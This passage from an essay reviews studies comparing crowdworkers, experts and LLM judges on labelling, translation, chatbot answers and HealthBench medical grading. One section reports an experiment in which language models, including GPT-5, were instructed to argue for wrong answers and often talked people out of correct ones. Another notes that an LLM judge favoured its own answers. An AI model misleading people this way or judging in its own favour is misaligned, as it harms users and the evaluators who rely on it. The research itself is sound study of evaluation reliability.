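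On the other four tasks, the pooled workers came close to the answer key or to earlier studies:

- When they rated how similar two words were, their averaged scores correlated at 0.952 with the established ones. An earlier study with ten people had reached 0.958.
- They judged whether one sentence followed from another with 89.7% accuracy. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.
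- They put two events from a news story in the right order 94% of the time.
- They identified which sense of "president" a text used in 176 of 177 cases. In the remaining case the workers had voted nine to one against the key, which had marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company. The key was wrong.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotion ratings of headlines. For five of the seven ratings, training on one worker label per headline gave better results on average than training on one expert's labels. They suggest that a single expert's bias affects all of that expert's labels, whereas different workers labelled different headlines, so their biases were mixed.

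Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn, such as telling an angry headline from a cheerful one. Fluent readers have years of practice at this, so the workers started well above chance and had no common misconception to overcome. A physicist judging a chemistry answer rarely has these advantages.

Medical images are a harder test. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked users of a phone app to judge whether ultrasound clips showed no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged ones. B-lines are bright streaks that can be a sign of fluid in the lungs. The reference answer for each of the 198 test clips was the majority verdict of six specialists.

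Users of the app could read tutorials, and after labelling a practice clip they immediately saw either the reference label or the crowd's settled label. The app counted a user's opinions only while their accuracy over the last 50 practice clips was at least 80%. Of 426 users, 114 met that threshold at some point, and about a third of the 99,238 opinions counted. The most accurate users won cash prizes.

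| | Crowd | Average specialist |
|---|---|---|
| All test clips | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| Clips with no B-lines | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Clips with separate B-lines | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Clips with merged B-lines | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Average of the three classes | 76.1% | 78.2% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. The specialists also had an advantage, since each had helped set the reference answers. When Duggan and colleagues scored each specialist against the other five, the specialists averaged 80.8% and the crowd 87.4%, a clear difference. But 70% of the test clips had no B-lines, and the crowd gained its lead on those. On clips with separate B-lines, the subtler finding, the crowd was right half the time. The specialists did better on these, but there were only 36 such clips, so their lead may also be due to chance.

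"Non-experts" is also a loose description of these users, since more than half of the 114 had medical experience, and this group gave 65% of the opinions that counted. Some of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company that runs the app.

The crowd's errors were correlated here too. Individual users levelled off at about 81% agreement with the reference, and each test clip drew about 41 counted opinions. Three independent judges at 81% would reach about 91% by majority vote, more than the 41 achieved. Duggan and colleagues also found that seven counted opinions did nearly as well as the full set. Some clips were probably ambiguous, since the six specialists were unanimous on only about half of them, and more votes cannot settle a clip when the reference is doubtful.

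### Translation: a crowd that preferred the wrong things

Researchers in machine translation relied on crowdworkers for years. The evidence supporting this practice came from older, weaker systems, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that it may not apply to better ones. As systems improve, their remaining errors may be visible only to someone who knows both languages well. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher marks than professional translators did and corrected very little.

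Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested the two groups on the same texts. They took news translations from a 2020 competition and included human translations among the entries. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored every passage from 0 to 6 on the same scale. A separate group of professionals marked each individual error and its severity, and their totals served as the study's best measure of quality. Five of the ten entries from Chinese into English show the difference (ranks in parentheses):

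| Translation | Crowd score | Professionals' score |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human translator B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans, a machine system | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP, a machine system | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| Online-B, a machine system | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The crowd and the professionals ranked the same system last, but the crowd ranked a machine first and one of the human translators seventh. The professionals ranked both human translators above every machine, as did the group that marked individual errors. The crowd was also more lenient, giving most entries about 5 out of 6, while the professionals gave them about 4.

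For English into German, Freitag and colleagues included a third human translation, made by linguists who reworded an existing one as much as they could. Professionals scored it above every machine, but crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two machines. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the idea that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. Raters can match a literal translation to the original word by word, and those who can't judge the meaning as a whole may mistake this match for quality.

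More ratings from the same kind of crowd worker would not have helped. Each crowd average for Chinese into English rests on about 2,000 ratings. If individual ratings vary by about a point, chance moves such an average by roughly 0.02 points, or somewhat more because only 70 people did the rating. That could explain why THUNLP finished 0.02 points ahead of translator A instead of just behind, but not why the crowd missed a gap that the professionals put at 0.36 points.

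### Beyond one person, one vote

If judges differ in skill, the better ones' votes should count for more. For independent judges and two options that are equally likely at the outset, a vote from a judge who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of that option by p/(1 − p). A judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9, and one who is right 60% of the time by 1.5. It therefore takes six judges at 60% to outweigh one at 90% who disagrees with them, because five votes multiply the odds by only 1.5⁵, or 7.6, while six multiply them by 11.4. A vote from a judge at 50% has no influence, and a vote from a judge at 40% counts as evidence for the other option.

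To weight votes by accuracy, developers usually test each judge on items with known answers, mixed in with the rest. Snow and colleagues did this on two of their tasks, and accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points for judging whether one sentence followed from another and 3.4 points for putting events in order. The 80% threshold in the lung ultrasound app is a cruder version, with every vote weighted either one or zero. The known items must resemble the real ones, since a rater who does well on easy chemistry questions may be no help on hard ones.

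In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene devised a method that estimates the right answers and each judge's error rates together from the pattern of votes, without an answer key. It gives more weight to judges who tend to agree with the others. If eight of eleven judges share a misconception, the method can mistake their agreement for accuracy and give less weight to the three who are right. When Kohli tried this method and weighting by accuracy on the LLM panels, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panels' actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers.

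Another approach is to choose the panel for variety. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became 25% to 56% more diverse by the researchers' measure, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The replaced models had made much the same errors as others on the panel.

Prelec and colleagues devised a rule that can overturn a majority without using any questions with known answers. Each person answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer it. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which Prelec and colleagues call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

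Suppose a chatbot claims, correctly, that a father can pass on a mutation affecting a mitochondrial protein, and 100 people judge the claim. Seventy reject it because they remember that children inherit mitochondria from their mothers, and on average they expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 30 know that cells make most mitochondrial proteins from genes in the nucleus and that few people are aware of this, so they expect 80% to reject the claim.

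On average, the 100 people predict that 87% will reject the claim, but only 70% do. Acceptance gets 30% of the votes, more than the 13% they expected, so the rule accepts the claim.

The rule works because the minority knows both the right answer and that most people don't have it. If the claim were false, perhaps 95% of people would reject it, but because it is true and some people know why, only 70% do. People who aren't sure which situation they are in predict something in between, so the wrong answer gets fewer votes than they predicted. Prelec and colleagues prove that for ideal voters the rule always picks the answer best supported by the available evidence, and that no method based only on votes and confidence can do the same. In their example, most people wrongly said that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania. They were about as confident as the people who said it wasn't,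 so weighting votes by confidence still produced the wrong answer.

On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The 14% figure is probably the better guide for a developer who hires crowdworkers, because only the general knowledge study used Mechanical Turk workers. Most predictions in that study were close to an even split, which gave the rule little chance to change the result. The rule also did better than the other methods on skin lesions, but the voters there were dermatologists.

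The rule fails when too few people know the answer. If only four of the 100 knew about the genes in the nucleus and everyone predicted that 90% would reject the claim, the actual 96% would exceed the prediction, and the rule would wrongly pick rejection. Using the rule on AI answers would require asking each rater one extra question, such as what share of other raters will prefer answer A.

### Crowds and experts on chatbot answers

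LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known pool of non-expert judgments of AI answers. Visitors see two models' answers side by side and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a leaderboard using a rating system based on Elo, the method used to rank chess players. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises the criticism that such votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and put only weak pressure on models to be factually correct.

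Testing whether experts would produce a different leaderboard from non-experts requires both groups to judge the same answers, and few datasets allow this. Jha (2026), an independent researcher, tried four datasets for the preprint *Whose Gold?* and could use two. One of the unusable datasets had a single rater for each conversation, and the other had kept only combined scores. The main usable dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each comparison.

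In 2,885 of these comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different verdicts in 23.6% of these cases, counting ties, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because raters agree more readily on easy comparisons. But if every split within a group counts as a tie, the groups chose opposite winners in 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons, because the same reversals, about 265, are divided by a larger total.

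It is also unclear how many of these reversals come from expertise. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so another pair of experts might also have reversed some verdicts. Jha's second dataset had no crowdworkers, yet its two groups, a benchmark's creators and the experts they had recruited, chose opposite winners in 8.5% of cases. MultiPref also has no answer key, so its data can't show whether the crowd or the experts are right when they disagree.

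The crowd's votes and the experts' votes ranked the six models in the same order. Jha argues that this was partly luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, while the two closest models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With more models spread over the same range of win rates, the gaps would shrink but the shifts would stay the same size.

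| Models on the leaderboard | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

These figures assume that the models are evenly spaced and that the shifts are random and independent. A single swap between neighbouring models counts as a change, so a 20-model leaderboard could still look much the same. Jha's calculation leaves out consistent preferences in the crowd. A crowd that prefers longer answers, for example, would push every model that writes them in the same direction.

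Averages hide individual comparisons in which the crowd and the experts prefer different answers, but a reward model learns from individual comparisons. Jha did not train a reward model, but he tested three LLM judges. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This may be because developers train such models largely on the preferences of paid crowdworkers, but he could not check this.

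In medicine, pooling LLM judges has not brought them closer to specialists either. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and three frontier models compared AI tools' answers to questions that had come up in patient care. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the rest. The average tau with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.5 it was −0.200, partly because the model favoured its own answers. A pooled jury of models scored −0.067, well below Gemini alone.

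## Polished but wrong medical answers: laypeople and doctors

The crowdworkers who ranked a machine translation above a human one seem to have relied on visible cues, and professional translators judged the same texts better. Medical answers offer similar cues. On the telemedicine site HealthTap, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. The language model GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer is grammatical and suitably cautious, but it is misleading if the doctor is right.

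A physician might catch the error by knowing where the air comes from. Other questions require knowing which detail matters. When a parent asked HealthTap about a three-month-old's cough, the doctor's reply depended on whether the baby was still feeding vigorously. A physician might also distrust smooth prose, which takes no medical knowledge. A person can have any one of these abilities without the others.

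### What laypeople accepted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how laypeople rate such answers in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). Their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes the method. The team took 150 questions with doctors' replies from HealthTap and generated a GPT-3 answer to each question. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high-accuracy if nobody said no and at most two said maybe, and as low-accuracy if most of the physicians said maybe or no. Of the GPT-3 answers, 56% were high-accuracy and 44% low-accuracy.

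"Low accuracy" is therefore broad enough to include an answer that one physician called accurate, three called "maybe," and none called wrong.

The researchers recruited 300 people online for three experiments of 100 each. Every participant read ten question-and-answer pairs, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In one experiment, 96 people who passed the screening rated answers without knowing who had written them. They judged validity with a yes or no and rated everything else on a scale from 1 to 5.

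| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants accepted 95% of the answers that physicians had approved and still accepted 87% of those that physicians had doubted. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as trustworthy and complete as the doctors' own, and rated the high-accuracy answers significantly higher than the doctors' on both measures.

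The finding on following advice is weaker than the preprint's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a high tendency to follow "potentially harmful" advice, but the physicians rated accuracy, strength and completeness, not harm. The participants were also not patients. They imagined asking their doctor the question and receiving the answer, which may itself encourage trust. They had not heard the physicians' doubts, and their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

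Length does not explain the ratings. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy AI answers 44 and the low-accuracy ones 40, and Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score. They conclude that they have controlled for language, but these measures miss many differences in the writing. One doctor's reply about taping fingers contained several misspellings and an unclosed bracket, and another began by repeating the patient's question. Readers said they understood the AI answers better, whether or not those answers were accurate.

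The comparison with doctors also favors the model. The psychology news site PsyPost notes that doctors tend to post on such forums voluntarily and probably weren't trying to write the most thorough answer they could. A low-accuracy AI answer that matches a hurried forum post may not match what a doctor would say in a consultation. This weakens the claim that people rate AI as highly as doctors, but it doesn't affect the 8-point gap between the two groups of AI answers, because the same model wrote both.

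### Physicians who knew the source

Shekar and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment on physicians. Three of the four who had judged the GPT-3 answers also rated the HealthTap doctors' answers, and they knew who had written each one. Six other general physicians from the same institutions rated answers from both sources without being told which was which. Each of the six saw 150 questions, half with a doctor's answer and half with GPT-3's. The team split them into two groups of three, and where one group saw the doctor's answer to a question, the other saw GPT-3's. Every answer received three ratings from physicians who knew its source and three from physicians who did not.

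The six who did not know the source rated the two kinds of answer about equally on accuracy, strength and completeness. The three who knew it rated the AI answers significantly lower on all three. The preprint treats this as a bias against AI. The effect is large, especially for accuracy.

Knowing that a machine wrote an answer may instead have made the three physicians read it more carefully and find real faults that the other six missed, which would also fit the numbers. Hiding the label would remove false rejections if it had made the physicians prejudiced, but would add false acceptances if it had made them more careful. Testing which explanation is right would require an independent answer key, but the study used the physicians' own verdicts as its key.

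Besides the label, the groups differed in the order of the answers. The physicians who knew the source rated all the AI answers before the doctors' answers, whereas the other six rated a mixture. Reading 150 GPT-3 answers first may have made the physicians rate their colleagues' answers more favorably. The very small p-values reflect the 150 answers per condition and provide little evidence about whether three other physicians would behave the same way.

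This experiment affects how to read the one on laypeople, because the physicians who sorted the answers into high and low accuracy knew that GPT-3 had written them. If knowing this made them harsh, some answers in the low-accuracy group were sound, and laypeople were right to accept those. Suppose a third of the low-accuracy answers were good, and laypeople accepted 95% of these, as they did in the high-accuracy group. Since laypeople accepted 87% of the whole low-accuracy group, they would have accepted 83% of the poor answers. If half were good, the figure would be 79%. So even if the physicians were strongly biased, laypeople would still have accepted about four in five poor answers.

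Shekar and colleagues did not give the physicians answers with known errors, so the study cannot show what share of errors a physician would catch. All the physicians were general physicians, and the study did not compare specialties or levels of seniority, although a cardiologist might well read an answer about pacemakers differently from one about coughs.

### Errors planted on purpose

When researchers plant errors themselves, they know where the errors are, which makes up for the lack of an answer key. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method with an LLM judge that scores teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. The study recruited 12 people from Taiwanese universities, all with a degree and teaching experience, and calls them experts. They watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored each on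 ten qualities from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores.

The researchers altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these alterations met their conditions for a fair test. They warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong and told them to check it, but did not mention planted errors.

| What the AI judge's score was | Raters who disagreed with it |
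|---|---|
| Correct | 10% |
| Planted, all 26 | 44% |
| Planted, too generous | 51% |
| Planted, too harsh | 40% |
| Planted, two points off | 29% |
| Planted, three points off | 41% |
| Planted, four points off | 55% |

The raters could tell correct scores from planted errors, rejecting the errors more than four times as often. But even after a warning, they accepted more than half of the errors, including nearly half of those that were four points off on a five-point scale.

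The raters' objections would be less useful if the AI erred less often. In the experiment, about a quarter of the compared scores were planted errors, and at these rates about 59% of the raters' objections were justified. If only one score in 20 were wrong, 1,000 scores would include 50 errors. Raters would catch 22 of them but also object to 95 of the 950 correct scores, so fewer than one objection in five would be justified.

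After seeing the AI's scores, raters revised only 17% of their own where the AI was correct and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. Dong and colleagues remark that raters often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own. A careful rater should do this, because the raters scored the video before they saw the AI's score and spotting an error in it gave them no reason to change theirs. Keeping a score was a mistake only where the AI was right and the rater had been wrong.

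On the unaltered scores, the raters' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. But one researcher had set the reference after reading those same comments. When Dong and colleagues used references built only from the raters' first scores, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of the gain may come from rating them a second time.

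The 44% measures general vigilance. The researchers excluded any planted error that a rater could detect only with knowledge from outside the video, so a biologist had no advantage over a mathematician. One unplanted error shows how much that exclusion matters. In a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator said that DNA is copied in prophase I, an early stage of the division. Cells actually copy their DNA before the division starts. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

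Teaching experience helped these people judge teaching, but they still didn't know when a cell copies its DNA. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an error that someone who knew the fact would have caught, though it is a single example and no biologist evaluated the answer.

### A label that lowers people's guard

Shekar and colleagues had also tested labels on laypeople. In their third experiment, they told each participant, at random, that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more under the "doctor" label than under the other two, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues infer that a good answer and a trusted source reinforce each other. However, a significant effect for one kind of answer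 and a non-significant effect for the other is weak evidence that the label affects trust in them differently.

A larger experiment found the opposite pattern, with the label mattering most for bad content. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 online participants to rate how logical 32 comments on news stories were. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should keep to tradition. Judging such an argument takes no specialist knowledge, so the experiment separates the effect of the label from that of knowing the subject. Participants saw the same comments under one of four labels or with no label.

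| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments without fallacies averaged about 3.84 whatever the label. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was roughly 1.4 points among people who saw no label and about 0.5 among people who saw a label naming a human author. The people who saw the human label also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests that they checked less.

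The "AI" label made almost no difference compared with no label, so in this case people were more lenient with a human author, not stricter with a machine. The physicians in the HealthTap study did become stricter, rating AI answers lower when they knew the source. Both groups favoured human work, but leniency leads evaluators to accept wrong answers, while strictness may lead them to reject correct ones.

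Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings barely changed with the label, but that does not make them better judges of the arguments. Gemini rated sound comments about 1.2 points higher than fallacious ones, and the other two models rated them about 0.7 points higher. The gap was 1.4 points for people who saw no label, though this comparison is rough because people and models may use the scale differently. Hiding the label from human raters would work at least as well as replacing them with a model.

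### An assistant that is always wrong

A physician who approves a faulty answer may never learn the outcome. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser without such feedback. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that an earlier group had scored 47%, about the same as guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model that had been instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

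The experiment that best separates knowledge from guesswork ended with a question that the participant had already answered correctly and with great confidence. The model argued for the wrong answer. After each earlier conversation, some participants had learned whether the model was right, and others had not.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Gave up the correct answer, with feedback | Gave up the correct answer, without feedback |
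|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, nearly half of the participants abandoned a correct answer to follow a model that had been wrong every time. The researchers estimated that only about 3% would have switched by chance. Feedback made people wary of the bad model, but it also made them more likely to believe the good model's one false claim, because of that model's record. A developer whose model is usually right should expect evaluators to be similarly likely to believe its errors.

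Knowing the answer seems to have offered some protection against persuasion. When Jones and colleagues chose the questions on which participants were least confident, the model persuaded them 84% of the time. On questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently, it succeeded 42% of the time, averaged over all the conditions with conversations. Confidence is a poor stand-in for expertise, though, since participants were also very sure of some wrong answers. The exit survey asked about expertise in physics, logic and probability, but none of the preregistered hypotheses concerned it. The experiments were not designed to show whether a physicist would have been harder to persuade.

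Discussing a question with the model made people more confident but not more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. An evaluator's increased confidence after reading an AI's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

A later experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders given the same instructions. Both tried to talk participants out of a confident answer.

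| Persuader | Success when arguing for the truth | Success when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

When the persuader was human, participants gave in to true answers about twice as often as to false ones. With GPT-5, the difference was 15 points and only marginally significant. This gap between human and model could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if fluent argument hides the weakness of a false claim. Human persuaders were least successful when they argued for a false answer they had rejected themselves, and a language model instructed to argue for a false answer may not show such reluctance. GPT-5's messages were also about four times longer than the humans'.

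### Knowing medicine and knowing AI text

Medical training does not teach physicians how language models make mistakes, but people with no medical training may learn this by using chatbots every day. Medical knowledge and experience with chatbots could each protect evaluators from being misled, but in different ways, and it is easy to confuse their effects.

Such experience might teach people to recognise AI text, which the HealthTap participants could not do reliably. Asked whether a doctor or a text generator had written each answer, they were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. They were as confident when wrong as when right, at about 4 on a 5-point scale.

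Recognizing that an adviser is an AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from being misled, though. In the comparison with human persuaders, 94% of the people who had talked to GPT-5 correctly said afterwards that their adviser was an AI. Participants also saw the right answer after each conversation. GPT-5 still moved them to a false answer in 63% of the last conversations in which it argued for one. Participants in the first experiment noticed that the unreliable model was often wrong, but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

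*Label Over Logic?* comes closest to testing experience with AI, because participants reported their expertise in it. Adjusting for reported expertise left the effect of the labels unchanged, but this does not show that familiarity gives no protection. The researchers assigned labels at random, and reported expertise was similar across the groups, so the adjustment was unlikely to change much. Testing whether experienced users are harder to sway would require comparing the size of the label effect in people with much and little experience.

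Evidence on expertise is thinner still. There is some evidence that knowing the fact helps, from the meiosis video and from the participants who held on to answers they were sure of. These experiments did not test whether knowing which detail matters helps. *Label Over Logic?* used arguments that need no outside knowledge to judge, *EduPanel* excluded planted errors that need it to detect, and the HealthTap physicians rated finished answers without an independent record of what was missing. The best evidence for this ability is still the earlier study in which people consulting chatbots about their symptoms left out details that a doctor would have asked about. As for distrusting polish, raters can evidently become stricter when they know a machine is involved, but this is useful only if the stricter ratings go to incorrect answers.

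Researchers could settle part of this inexpensively by reusing the 150 HealthTap questions. A panel that did not know the sources could check every answer against clinical guidelines and record each error, including omissions. Laypeople and a new group of physicians from several specialties, some senior and some in training, would then judge the answers, with the label shown to a random half of each group. Counting false acceptances and false rejections for each group would show whether the label had made the original three physicians more careful or only less generous.

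## Physicians grading chatbot answers: HealthBench

In the HealthTap study, four physicians decided which GPT-3 answers were accurate, and no larger group checked them. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025, includes a much larger set of physician judgments. At least two physicians judged each item in that set, so researchers can measure how often physicians disagree and look for the reasons.

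### A rubric for each conversation

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or clinician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. Language models generated some of the conversations, and people trying to make models fail wrote others. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that most of the conversations are synthetic and that OpenAI filtered them for realism before physicians wrote the grading criteria.

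Each conversation's criteria form its rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible.

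Suppose a rubric awards 8 points for telling the parents of a feverish newborn to seek urgent care and 4 for asking the baby's temperature, and deducts 6 for recommending aspirin. An answer that urges urgent care, doesn't ask about the temperature and recommends aspirin earns 2 points out of a possible 12, or 17%.

Once physicians have written a rubric, GPT-4.1 can use it to grade any number of models, but it can only give credit for the points they listed, at the weights they chose. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians did not explain why they weighted one point above another or tie their criteria to published evidence. It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines instead.

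The wording of a criterion also affects the score. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations with physician-written criteria. Some criteria give full points for mentioning "at least one of the following", so an answer with one item from a list of three earns as much as an answer with all three. Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separate items, divided the points among them, and had the same LLM judge mark the same answers again. They also split criteria that demand "all of the following", which raises scores because partial answers then earn some points. With both kinds split, the average scores of six models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one judge and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another, and the models' ranking did not change. Dixit and Hosseini accept that the physicians may have intended the original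 wording.

HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria for critical behaviour, such as sending someone to hospital in an emergency. Several physicians validated these criteria, which apply to 3,671 of the conversations. OpenAI asked physicians to mark whether models' answers met each relevant criterion, so that it could compare their grades with GPT-4.1's.

### Physicians' own answers as a baseline

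OpenAI had physicians answer HealthBench conversations themselves, according to *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. Physicians who wrote without AI scored lowest. When physicians could edit answers from models available in September 2024, they improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' answers.

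The gap persisted on HealthBench Professional, where physicians had unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
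| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. ChatGPT for Clinicians leads the physicians by 15 points, which is more than any shift that Dixit and Hosseini found in a model's average score, but GPT-5.4 alone leads by only 4.4 points. Dixit and Hosseini did not regrade the physicians' answers, so nobody knows whether splitting the criteria would narrow or widen that lead.

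OpenAI cautions that doctors don't usually write chat-style replies. Rubrics also reward coverage. If a rubric has eleven equally weighted criteria, a physician who writes three accurate sentences that meet five of them scores 45%. A model that writes three paragraphs and meets seven scores 64%, though the physician made no mistake. Whether meeting the two extra criteria would have helped the patient depends on how well the rubric's writers chose them.

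Physicians no longer clearly outperform the models on HealthBench, a test that physicians wrote. This weakens the case for using them as the expert group in a sandwiching experiment, although their low scores for writing answers don't show that they grade badly.

### How often physicians disagree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on the consensus criteria, covering 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation, so a single answer can produce several cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of verdicts and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

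Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds respectable, but chance alone would produce most of it. Expected agreement is 0.77² + 0.23², or 0.646, so Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The physicians' agreement was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect. The figure is approximate because 5.9% of cases had three to five graders, and a case where one of five graders dissented counts as a split even though most pairs of graders agreed. Counting pairs instead of cases would raise kappa by about 0.02.

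Borgohain and Mariathas next asked why verdicts differ. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in verdicts into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others on everything |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
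| The remainder, which the study assigns to the case | 81.8% | Everything specific to this answer, this criterion and this physician's reading of them |

The 2.4% means that a typical physician's pass rate is within about seven percentage points of the average. Seven physicians were unusually strict or lenient, but removing their verdicts lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 points.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between answers that both physicians noticed. The kappa calculation roughly separates the two. Two physicians' verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, compared with the 35% expected if their verdicts were unrelated. About 64% of the variation (22.5/35) therefore lies between physicians looking at the same case. Subtracting the 2.4% for differences in physicians' general strictness leaves roughly 60%, which comes from physicians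 reading a particular case differently. The other 20 percentage points or so of the 81.8% come from some answers meeting a criterion and others failing it in ways that both physicians saw.

Physicians may read a case differently because of lasting differences between them, such as how much they care about a missing warning or how well they know the drug in question. Their verdicts may also depend on mood, fatigue or what they happened to notice, and might change on a second reading. The HealthBench data can't separate these explanations because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency of the second kind could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder. They extrapolate to chatbot answers from a study in which pathologists who re-read the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

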